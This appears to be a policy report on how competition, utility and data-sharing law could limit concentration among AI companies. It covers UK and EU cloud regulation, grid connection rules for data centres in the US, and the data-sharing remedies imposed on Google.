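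Committed-spend agreements give a customer lower prices for promising to spend a certain amount. A customer that hasn't yet spent the full amount has a reason to place new work with the same provider. The CMA nevertheless concluded that these agreements don't currently harm competition, because rivals can compete against them profitably. It took a similar view of providers' free credits, but warned that larger credits could do harm. These conclusions describe the whole market, in which most customers are ordinary businesses. But an AI developer that has promised one provider tens of billions of dollars, as Anthropic has promised Microsoft, can't easily take that spending elsewhere, even if moving its data costs nothing.

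A provider can also favour its own AI models, or those of a developer in which it has invested, for example by selling them at lower prices or connecting them more closely to a customer's data. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, but expected that role to grow. Eleven months later, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The difference may reflect how quickly businesses took up AI between the two investigations. All three of the largest providers also sell access to other developers' models, so a provider is more likely to favour its own models by offering them on better terms than by excluding the rest.

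### Market shares and dependence

Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, puts AWS's share of the global cloud market at about 28 percent, Azure's at 21 percent and Google Cloud's at 14 percent. Together they contribute about 1,420 points to the HHI:

28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421

That total is below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The other 37 percent of sales would add about 137 points if ten equal companies shared it and about 342 if four did, which still leaves the total under 1,800. The market would cross the threshold only if about three companies, each nearly as large as Google Cloud, made almost all of the remaining sales.

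The result is different for a narrower market that the CMA examined separately, basic infrastructure (processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area. AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent in 2024, and Google had between 5 and 10 percent. Squaring and adding even the lowest of these shares gives 1,825 (30² + 30² + 5²), and the highest give 3,300.

Neither calculation measures how much customers depend on their providers. The index would be the same whether customers could switch easily or not at all. A customer that can't switch faces something close to a monopoly once it has chosen a provider, however many companies competed for its business. Kirkwood notes that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted hospitals, schools and police forces, although Microsoft has only about a fifth of the global cloud market.

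The index also treats companies as independent when they may not be. Amazon and Google count as separate competitors, although both have invested in Anthropic. Many software companies that compete with the large providers' databases and tools also rent infrastructure from them, so the CMA considered these companies a weak check on the providers.

Another problem for AI is that the shares cover all cloud sales. A developer can't train a frontier model on ordinary servers, so a provider's share of the whole market may differ greatly from its share of the AI chips available to rent. Specialist companies such as CoreWeave rent out many AI chips but have a small share of the wider market.

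### Fee cuts in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 percent above competitive levels, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies strategic market status in cloud services, which would have allowed the CMA to impose binding rules on them.

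The board chose not to open those cases. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published in March, explains that AWS and Microsoft had offered changes of their own and that a case about Microsoft's business software would bring greater immediate benefits. Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers who switch, even if they move only one service. Customers would get at least 180 days to finish moving, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Those who use several clouds would pay no more than cost for most transfers between them. The companies also promised direct connections between their data centres and Google's, so that customers could link them with less engineering work.

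The decision divided opinion. Tech Policy Press' *How the UK Retreated on Cloud* criticized it for leaving Amazon with "no designation, no formal probe, no binding requirements". In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, the investigation's former chair, Kip Meek, called the approach "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", while Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce.

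Hansford's warning applies more to the promised technical work than to the fee terms. AWS and Microsoft agreed to write the fee terms into their UK contracts, so a customer could sue a provider that broke them. Customers have no such right to the technical work, so if either company does it badly or late, the CMA's main recourse is to open the formal case it put off in March.

Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AWS and Microsoft had connected their data centres directly to a rival's, starting with Google's, and dropped fees for customers who leave. The CMA asked them to do more to reduce technical barriers by making it easier to move systems and to manage logins and permissions across clouds. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA began gathering evidence from developers on both points in November,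 including on their use of Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across many machines. It plans another update in spring 2027. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) confirms that a full cloud investigation remains possible.

### Microsoft's business software and rivals to Copilot

Microsoft had made no material progress on the licensing terms that the CMA criticised, and the board gave this as one reason for investigating its business software. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, covering Windows, Office, security tools, server software and databases. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. Microsoft would be the third company with the status, after Google and Apple.

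After designation, the CMA would still have to consult on conduct rules and impose them before any licence had to change. It wants to look early at what Microsoft charges rival cloud providers for its software, and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

Office workers get much more out of an AI assistant that can read their documents, email and calendars. Many organisations keep these in Microsoft's software, so Microsoft can affect how well a rival assistant such as Anthropic's Claude works there. The CMA could require Microsoft to give rival assistants the same connections that Copilot has, or to sell Office without Copilot at a lower price. In 2025 Microsoft made similar commitments to the European Commission, agreeing to offer its Office products without the meeting software Teams and to let competing products work with them.

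Microsoft disagrees with the CMA's view and says that all its products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable. If the CMA acts, rival developers could reach customers who now use Copilot because it came with their other software, but the rules would not give those developers more computing capacity to run their models.

### The EU's first cloud gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, the first cloud services to come under the Digital Markets Act. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, but their cloud services had not met the law's usual numerical thresholds.

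To pass the first test, which is about size, a company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Amazon and Microsoft pass easily. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Kirkwood explains that individual users are hard to count because cloud providers sell mostly to organisations. A bank may hold a single contract with AWS while millions of people use the banking app that runs on it.

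The DMA also allows the Commission to designate a company on qualitative grounds. The Commission must show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that its service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable. It considers factors such as size, lock-in, switching costs and whether the company also owns related businesses.

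The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and reached preliminary findings in June 2026. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two companies are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have held leading positions for nearly two decades. Proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave, and heavy investment in AI reinforces the companies' position. AWS and Azure have six months, until June 2027, to comply with the Act. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

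Legislators wrote the DMA mainly with consumer platforms in mind, and its duties suit cloud services unevenly.

| DMA article | What it requires | Use in cloud markets |
|---|---|---|
| 6(2) | A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them | Stops a provider from studying a software company's data to build a rival product |
| 6(6) | Users must be able to switch between the applications and services they reach through the platform | Could separate the provider's software from its cloud |
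| 6(9) | Users must be able to move their data continuously and in real time | Helps customers change provider or use several |
| 6(13) | Conditions for ending a service must be proportionate | Limits exit penalties |
| 5(8) | A gatekeeper may not make users sign up for another of its major platform services | Limited, because AI models are not on the DMA's list of platform services |
| 6(7) | Operating systems and virtual assistants must work with rivals' products | Does not cover cloud services |
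| 6(12) | Business users must get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Covers only app stores, search engines and social networks |

Kirkwood singles out articles 6(6) and 6(9) of the DMA as applying directly. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Commission official also pointed to the limits on using customers' data and on exit penalties. Article 6(12), the DMA's nearest equivalent to common carriage, does not cover cloud services.

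The European Commission is running a third investigation into whether the DMA's duties are adequate for cloud markets, and it can use the results to update those duties. Its *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* lists the subjects of expert meetings planned for July 2026: interoperability and other technical features, the financial conditions for buying cloud services, and other contract terms.

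Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon will challenge its designation in court. As Faisal summarizes it, the company argues that the decision is wrong on the facts and the law and could deter investment, slow Europe's access to AI and raise costs. Easier switching could indeed reduce what a provider expects to earn from a new data centre. But the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had earned well above their cost of capital for years, so they could lose some of that profit and still have good reason to build.

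Microsoft objects that the Commission has ignored the growing power of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini models. Open Markets Institute Europe, a campaign group, welcomes the designations in *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, but also wants the Commission to investigate Google. Microsoft's objection has some force on AI. A test for an entrenched position favours past evidence, and Google's smaller share of cloud sales is a poor measure of its strength in AI, where it has its own chips and frontier models.

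### The Data Act's switching rules

Google must follow the EU's Data Act, which covers cloud providers of every size. The Act's rules on switching providers have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

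The Act phases out switching fees. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than the switch costs the provider, including data transfer. After that date, it may not charge for switching. A customer who stays and uses several clouds at once may still have to pay for data transfers, but only at cost.

The technical duties depend on the service. A provider of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new provider. Providers of other services, such as databases, must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. Providers don't have to develop new technology for a competitor or give away trade secrets. A customer can therefore take its data out of a proprietary database but may still have to rewrite the programs that used the database.

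Some of these benefits have spread beyond the EU. In September 2025, Microsoft capped standard multi-cloud transfer fees at cost in both the UK and the EU, and it has promised British customers the technical standards it adopts under the Act. American customers have no similar right under federal law, but since 2024 all three large providers have offered to waive egress fees for customers who leave.

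### Who receives scarce AI chips

The right to switch cloud providers is most useful when another provider has spare capacity. In a shortage, an AI developer could move all its data out of AWS free of charge and then wait months for chips at Azure. Easier switching still gives the developer some protection, because a provider has less power to threaten a customer who can run the same software elsewhere. But neither the DMA's duties for cloud services nor the Data Act requires a provider with spare chips to accept a new customer, or to treat customers equally when it runs short.

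Cloud providers already choose how to divide AI processors between their customers and their own projects. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the AI processors that Microsoft had recently installed. Microsoft had kept some for Copilot and its own research. A company has ordinary business reasons to do this, but it could use the same discretion to hold back a rival developer.

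The CMA gave AI chips little weight in its analysis of cloud competition because few customers rent them, and most who do are AI developers. That made sense in a study of how British businesses buy computing. But those few customers matter most for the concentration of power because they include companies that build frontier models.

British law comes closest to providing a remedy. If the Competition and Markets Authority gave a cloud provider strategic market status, it could require the provider to trade on fair and reasonable terms, and forbid it to discriminate between customers or favour its own products. Such rules could cover how the provider allocates chips. They would have to protect British users, though, and might have little effect on training in American data centres.

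In the United States, *Trinko* leaves most companies free to choose their customers. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal to make cloud providers common carriers would change that for those providers, but a regulator would still have to decide how to allocate chips during a shortage. Selling them to the highest bidder would treat everyone alike but favour the richest developers, while serving customers in order of application would favour those who had reserved capacity years ahead.

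No rule described here limits how much capacity a provider may own. Merger law could stop AWS from buying a large rival, but competition law encourages providers to grow by building more data centres, because extra supply tends to lower prices. A provider could obey every rule on fees, portability and licensing while doubling its share of the world's AI chips. The CMA says that government, not a competition authority, should decide whether the UK sponsors computing capacity of its own.

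## Control of electricity for data centres

Competition law lets a cloud provider build as many data centres as it can afford, but each one needs electricity. A campus that draws a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) uses about as much as 800,000 American homes. Electricity is the only main input to AI that American law already treats as a utility. Regulators approve the charges for delivering it, and local utilities must generally serve the customers in their territory.

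In principle, an official with the power to refuse data centres a grid connection could stop an AI company from growing. But utility law developed to protect customers from the company that owns the wires, and an AI company buying electricity is one of those customers.

### Who decides on a connection

The owner of a planned data centre usually applies to the local utility for power, and a state commission oversees the utility's retail terms. In much of the United States, a grid operator runs the high-voltage transmission network on behalf of many utilities. The largest grid operator, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of thirteen states and Washington, DC, including the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity.

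Before a large data centre can draw power, engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what new equipment it would require. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, treats that study as part of transmission service and therefore as a federal matter. States still regulate retail sales, including who may make them, and control where companies build. Texas has its own main grid, where the state commission does most of what FERC does elsewhere.

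### How rivals gained the use of private wires

Otter Tail Power Company supplied electricity to small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, usually under franchises lasting ten to twenty years. When some franchises expired, several towns wanted to run their own local networks and buy power elsewhere. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power over its transmission lines, a service called wheeling.

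In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Otter Tail had violated the Sherman Act by using its control of transmission to keep its retail monopoly. The company argued that federal regulation had displaced antitrust law, but the federal regulator then had no power to order a utility to carry other suppliers' electricity over its lines. In 1935, Congress had considered making utilities common carriers and decided against it.

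The judgment helped towns in Otter Tail's territory, but towns elsewhere might have needed their own lawsuits. In 1996, FERC replaced this case-by-case approach with a general rule. Order 888 required utilities that owned interstate transmission lines to publish an open-access tariff, offering others the same service they gave themselves. It also imposed functional separation, which let a utility keep both its power plants and its lines but required it to follow the same tariff as its competitors when it used the lines for its own wholesale trades. A companion order separated the staff who sold power from those who ran the lines.

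A similar rule for cloud computing would let Amazon keep its AI business but require its AI teams to get chips on the same terms as outside developers.

### What open access achieved

Independent companies built or bought many power plants, and by the 2010s they generated more than a third of American electricity. *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) compared regions before and after they adopted wholesale markets and found that the markets cut production costs by about $3 billion a year, largely because cheaper plants ran more often. Customers did not necessarily receive the savings. *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (MacKay and Mercadal) found that generators' higher markups outweighed the efficiency gains.

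Functional separation also proved hard to enforce. FERC concluded in 1999, and again in 2007, that utilities could still favour their own power plants. It encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent grid operators, which own no plants. This experience supports Narechania and Sitaraman's view that structural separation is easier to enforce.

Customers can face market power even when competitors can use the wires freely, as happened in California. The state opened its wholesale market in 1998. Its large utilities had sold most of their gas-fired plants and had to buy power mainly in short-term auctions, while a freeze kept them from raising retail prices. In the summer of 2000, wholesale power cost $8.98 billion, up from $2.04 billion a year earlier. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak,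 2002) attributed 59 percent of the increase to market power. Rolling blackouts followed in 2001, and the utility PG&E went bankrupt.

Order 888 did not stop generators from holding back output. FERC had let them charge market prices because each had a fairly small share of the market, but even a company with a small share can have market power in a shortage. If a state needs 45,000 MW on a hot day and has 46,000 MW available, any company with more than 1,000 MW can cause a blackout by shutting down its plants. A small cloud provider could have similar power over AI developers if every other provider's chips were already taken.

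### Federal rules for very large customers

PJM has forecast that its peak demand will rise by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with 30,000 MW of that coming from data centres. Some of the requests behind such forecasts are speculative, and developers may apply in several places for a single project. The numbers can also change quickly. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts said that a planned purchase of extra power could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

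In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large customers. State regulators objected that this could intrude on their authority. FERC responded in June 2026 with orders to six grid operators. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over the connections themselves.

FERC told PJM to justify its existing rules or explain how it would change them. FERC suggested a non-refundable application fee, financial commitments that grow as a request advances, and disclosure of duplicate requests. Studies would take no more than 60 to 90 days. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, as Howland reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

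The grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is at least four times as long as FERC suggested. Other proposals deal with customers who can cut their use when asked or who bring their own generating capacity.

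FERC has been wary of making data centres wait for power or go without it when supply is short. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could connect large data centres only when it could serve them reliably. FERC refused in March 2026, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports. It found that the monitor had not shown PJM's rules to be unjust or discriminatory, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026).

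PJM then proposed to cut off large customers first if they had not brought matching new generation. On 9 October FERC rejected most of that plan too, saying it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

### Texas and the state tariffs

Texas has gone further than FERC. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires large customers that connect after 2025 to accept being cut off in a grid emergency. According to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, applicants must also pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and prove that they control the site and can pay for their share of the network.

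A draft Texas rule of March 2026 would add a penalty for large electricity customers that drop out of the interconnection process. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that the utility would first take its costs from the customer's deposit, then return only a fifth of what remained. *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that in June the state commission set criteria for the first batch of projects in a new approval system, but reduced the non-refundable fees.

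Other states rely on special tariffs. AEP Ohio, a utility, had stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio while it assessed the grid (JD Supra, *Regulating the Surge*). In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff that applies only to data centres (PUCO 2025). The commission's stated reason for treating these customers separately was that they pose a "different type of risk" (quoted by EPRI, an industry research institute).

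| Rule | Customers covered | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary's proposal | Above 20 MW | Led to FERC's June orders | FERC |
| FERC's suggested definition for PJM | 50 MW or more, connected above 69 kilovolts | PJM has filed proposals | FERC |
| Texas's draft connection rule | 75 MW or more | Proposed in March 2026 | Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) |
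| AEP Ohio's tariff | Above 25 MW | Approved in July 2025 | Vorys |

### Who gains from deposits and minimum bills

Under the Ohio tariff, a data centre pays for up to 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65 percent, according to Vorys, a law firm. Contracts run for eight years after the data centre has had up to four years to build up its demand.

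Suppose a company reserves 100 MW at an illustrative price of $10 per kilowatt a month. Its minimum bill would peak at 85,000 kW × $10, or $850,000 a month. If the data centre's peak demand is only 50 MW, charges based on use would come to $500,000, so the company would pay the other $350,000 for capacity it doesn't use. According to Power Magazine, the company can leave five years after the build-up period ends by paying 36 months of minimum charges. At $850,000 a month, that would be $30.6 million.

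The tariff makes households less likely to pay for lines built for a data centre that never opens. Developers with firm plans also benefit when speculative applicants drop out. After the tariff took effect, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW.

Large technology companies can bear these costs most easily. A 100 MW data centre full of AI chips might cost $4 billion, so the exit fee in the example would be less than 1 percent of the investment. The tariff's heavier collateral requirements do not apply to companies with strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral, such as Microsoft. A newer cloud company with weak credit may have to set money aside.

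However, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the tariff, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The consumer advocate says their alternative would have moved more of the cost onto households. The tariff can therefore cost the largest companies money and still leave them better placed than smaller rivals.

Rules about reserved capacity can have a similar effect. One version of the Texas bill required utilities to preserve the capacity of a customer that had met the financial conditions. This protects a developer from losing its place after spending heavily on a site, but it also lets a rich company secure power years before a rival can. In Ohio, a data centre operator can reduce its reservation by assigning up to a quarter of its load to another data centre, which may give the operator some influence over who receives the power.

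### Why utilities may build too much

Regulators usually let a utility recover its operating costs and earn a set return on the capital it has invested. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, showed that this can reward a utility for using too much capital. In their model, the firm has revenue R, operating costs C and capital K, and the regulator limits its return to s:

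(R − C) / K ≤ s

If the firm can raise capital at a lower rate, r, each extra dollar of capital lets it keep up to s − r in additional profit. The firm then acts as though capital cost it:

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the limit on returns constrains the firm. Because s exceeds r, the result is always below the true cost, r. The firm therefore buys equipment even when labour, fuel or better management would do the job more cheaply.

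A utility can profit from building unnecessary equipment if regulators let it earn more than its cost of capital. For example, a utility that raises money at 7 percent and is allowed to earn 9 percent gains $10 million a year from a $500 million transmission line. Paying data centres to use less power for a few hours might make the line unnecessary, but would earn the utility no return. Economists who tested this theory on power companies in the 1970s disagreed about whether the effect was real. The incentive disappears if regulators set the return at the true cost of capital, or refuse to let the utility charge for unnecessary equipment.

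Where the effect does operate, a utility has good reason to welcome an AI company and little reason to restrain it. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that the minimum bills raise the utility's revenue, and cites its own expert's warning of billions of dollars in new costs for customers. Extra lines could also help smaller developers connect, although other customers may have to pay for the lines.

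Regulators are trying to reduce the incentive. FERC suggested that PJM always consider cheaper ways to get more capacity from existing lines in its studies, such as better conductors, and explain any decision to build traditional upgrades instead. The draft Texas rule would subtract fees and forfeited deposits from the capital on which a utility earns its return. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, expects this to reduce utilities' earnings, potentially by a significant amount.

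### Power plants at the data centre

A developer can avoid part of this system by generating its own power. When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it ran gas turbines on site because the grid could not yet supply enough electricity. Such a plant still needs fuel and environmental permits, but the developer depends less on the local utility.

Other companies have tried to connect data centres directly to existing plants. In November 2024 FERC blocked an arrangement that would have let a Pennsylvania nuclear plant supply more power directly to an adjoining Amazon data centre. Critics said Amazon would benefit from the grid without paying its share. In December 2025, however, FERC ordered PJM to offer new services for data centres that share a connection with a power plant. The chair, Laura Swett, said clear rules would "help release the bottleneck" in large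 investments, according to a FERC fact sheet.

*FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2026) describes the options, which include reserving a fixed amount of grid power or taking power that PJM may interrupt. An interruptible connection can start before the network upgrades are finished (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*). A developer with its own power plant can accept interruptions that would shut down a competitor without one.

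Regulators keep some control over data centres that use on-site generation. FERC has accepted a 50 MW limit on how much of a customer's own generation can reduce its transmission charges in PJM (National Law Review). Texas has adopted a separate rule for large customers that share a site with an existing power plant (Texas Secretary of State, 2026).

Some technology companies are also buying power developers. In December 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which builds power plants alongside data centres, for $4.75 billion plus debt. FERC must approve many purchases of power companies. It reviews their effects on electricity markets, rates and regulation, but would not normally consider how the electricity would help the buyer's AI business. Congress repealed a stricter law on utility ownership, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, in 2005.

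AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes structural separation, which could include barring large technology companies from owning energy companies. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, also suggests barring private-equity firms from owning utilities. The ban on technology companies would keep AI companies more dependent on suppliers that regulators oversee, but it would also discourage some of the richest investors from financing new plants. AI companies could still reserve a plant's output by contract. Seven months after FERC blocked the Pennsylvania arrangement, Amazon agreed to buy 1,920 MW from the same plant's owner, mostly through the grid.

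### Could a regulator refuse power to limit an AI company?

Federal law gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) little room to pursue aims outside energy regulation. The Federal Power Act requires transmission terms to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), a civil rights organisation asked FERC's predecessor to ban racial discrimination in employment by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the agency's duty to serve the public interest was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The agency could act on employment discrimination only where it affected matters within its remit, such as the costs a utility passed on to customers.

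On that reasoning, FERC could not deny transmission to a developer on the ground that its models might give it too much political influence. FERC can consider competition, since the Supreme Court held in *Gulf States Utilities* (1973) that the agency had to weigh the anticompetitive effects of a utility's bond issue. But that case concerned competition in electricity, and extending it to competition among AI models would be a large step.

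Size is a safer legal basis. A regulator can place stricter conditions on a 1,000 MW customer because a sudden change in its demand could destabilise the grid, though such conditions can still be disputed. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that an industry representative threatened to sue if new Texas standards imposed substantive requirements on members of the representative's group. A commission lawyer compared the standards to rules for home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. A rule based on size would affect the largest AI developers most, but they could divide their computing among smaller sites or different states.

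State legislatures have more freedom than regulators. Many already let utilities offer discounts to customers that bring jobs, so regulators can sometimes consider more than cost and reliability. A legislature could probably also tell its utility commission to limit the electricity supplied to AI developers above a certain size, although the companies would challenge the law in court. In Canada, British Columbia's government suspended new connections for cryptocurrency miners in 2022, and a court upheld the suspension in 2024.

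As with mergers, officials would gain power if they could refuse electricity on political grounds. The duty to treat customers equally limits that danger, but it also protects an AI company whose power has become a threat.

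## Control of data

Any number of AI developers can train on the same data, whereas a chip or a megawatt can serve only one at a time. A court can therefore make a company share its data and still let the company use it. How much such an order would help rivals depends on whether they could get the data elsewhere and how quickly it goes out of date.

### Four kinds of data

Developers first train language models on public text, mostly from the web. Rivals can copy much of it, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away billions of pages. But many sites now block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, and in July 2025 the network company Cloudflare began blocking them by default for new customers. Google has an advantage. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that reviewed the European Commission's reasoning in a case on search data, nearly all websites admit Google's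 crawler because they need to appear in its results.

Developers also pay for archives of news, books and other material. News Corp's 2024 licence to OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, a price that a large developer can afford more easily than a start-up. Rivals can usually buy the same archive unless the first licence is exclusive, but an owner may refuse to license its own competitor. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on material from Thomson Reuters, a rival. Four months later a judge in California held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, in a case where the two sides' products didn't compete.

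User interactions are much harder to obtain, because rivals can't collect them from outside. A search engine or chatbot records what people ask, which results they choose and when they rephrase a question. Rivals can use a model to generate plausible questions, but not to find out which answers real people preferred. PPC Land reports estimated global search shares of around 90 percent for Google and 5 percent for Microsoft's Bing. At those shares, a query that Google receives 36 times a month would reach Bing about twice, too rarely to show which result works best.

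AI agents, which carry out tasks such as repairing software, produce records of which steps worked. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that its autocomplete model handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company said it could release an updated model and collect users' responses in about two hours. Rivals can partly replace such feedback by running agents in simulated workplaces, where a program checks whether each task succeeded. Simulation works well for code, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but is less useful for contract negotiation, where only the customer may know whether the result was good. Many business contracts stop developers from training on the customer's data, so the developer with the most customers doesn't necessarily have the most usable feedback.

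### Does data protect the leader?

The argument that control of data can entrench a leading company comes from search. More users give a search engine more data, the data improves its results, and better results attract more users. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) described what the industry calls the "80-20 problem". A newcomer with enough capital can fairly soon build an index that answers 80 percent of queries, but the remaining 20 percent require obscure pages that are hard to find. Chatbots have the same problem when they look up web pages before answering, a process called grounding. The European Commission believes that Google's search data already makes its chatbots better at finding web content than ChatGPT or Claude.

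Sceptics reply that extra data brings diminishing returns. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the part of a language model's error caused by limited training text shrinks in proportion to

D^(−0.28)

where D is the amount of text. Ten times as much text cuts this part of the error roughly in half (10^(−0.28) ≈ 0.52), and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. A rival with less text may be able to make up the difference with a better design.

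Mehta's findings include some of the best evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2024 and Gemini had 7 percent, although Google had far more search data. Google considered using records of queries and clicks in pre-training, the first stage of building Gemini, but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. DeepSeek also challenged the leading American developers without first having many users.

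The two sides are largely describing different products. User data greatly helps search engines find the right web page, but there is much less evidence that it determines who can build a frontier model. Agents could make user data more important if the most valuable tasks turn out to be ones that developers can't simulate.

### The 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents

American enforcers have made a dominant company share its knowledge before. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone service, from Western Electric, the manufacturer it owned and bought its equipment from. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents without royalties. There were nearly 8,000 of them, many unrelated to telephones.

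Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with those patents. Patents cite earlier ones that they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The economists matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age and technical field that had attracted as many citations before the lawsuit. They then compared the two groups:

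effect = (change in citations to Bell's patents) − (change in citations to the matched patents)

The subtraction removes trends that affected a whole field, such as a boom in electronics. The 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17 percent, mainly through young and small companies. AcaWiki's *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* gives the period as five years. The method would overstate the gain if some inventors switched from the matched patents to Bell's free ones.

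The increase appeared only outside telecommunications. Bell's telephone companies, which stayed with AT&T until the break-up agreed in 1982, kept buying from Western Electric. A newcomer could therefore use Bell's patents to make better telephone equipment but had few customers for it. Companies that used the patents to make other products, such as computers, didn't need Bell as a customer.

### What Google must share in the United States

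In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the exclusive default. Those contracts covered about half of American search queries. Because the contracts had kept data from rivals, Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share some of it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) settled the details that December.

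Google must supply rivals with two sets of data at the marginal cost of collecting and delivering them. One set describes its index of the web. For each page, it includes the address, the dates when Google first saw and last visited the page, a spam score, a note of any duplicates and a device-type marker. Google doesn't have to supply the pages themselves, so a rival still has to visit and process billions of them.

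The other set contains data on users' searches. It includes the data used for Glue, a log of queries and how people responded to the results, and for RankEmbed, an AI model that helps rank pages. Google keeps its algorithms, ranking signals and trained models. A rival receives the index data once, around the time it qualifies. Google must release the user data at least twice during the judgment's six-year term, and the court will decide how many more times.

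The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee. An applicant must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must requalify every year. These conditions give officials some discretion over which AI companies receive the data.

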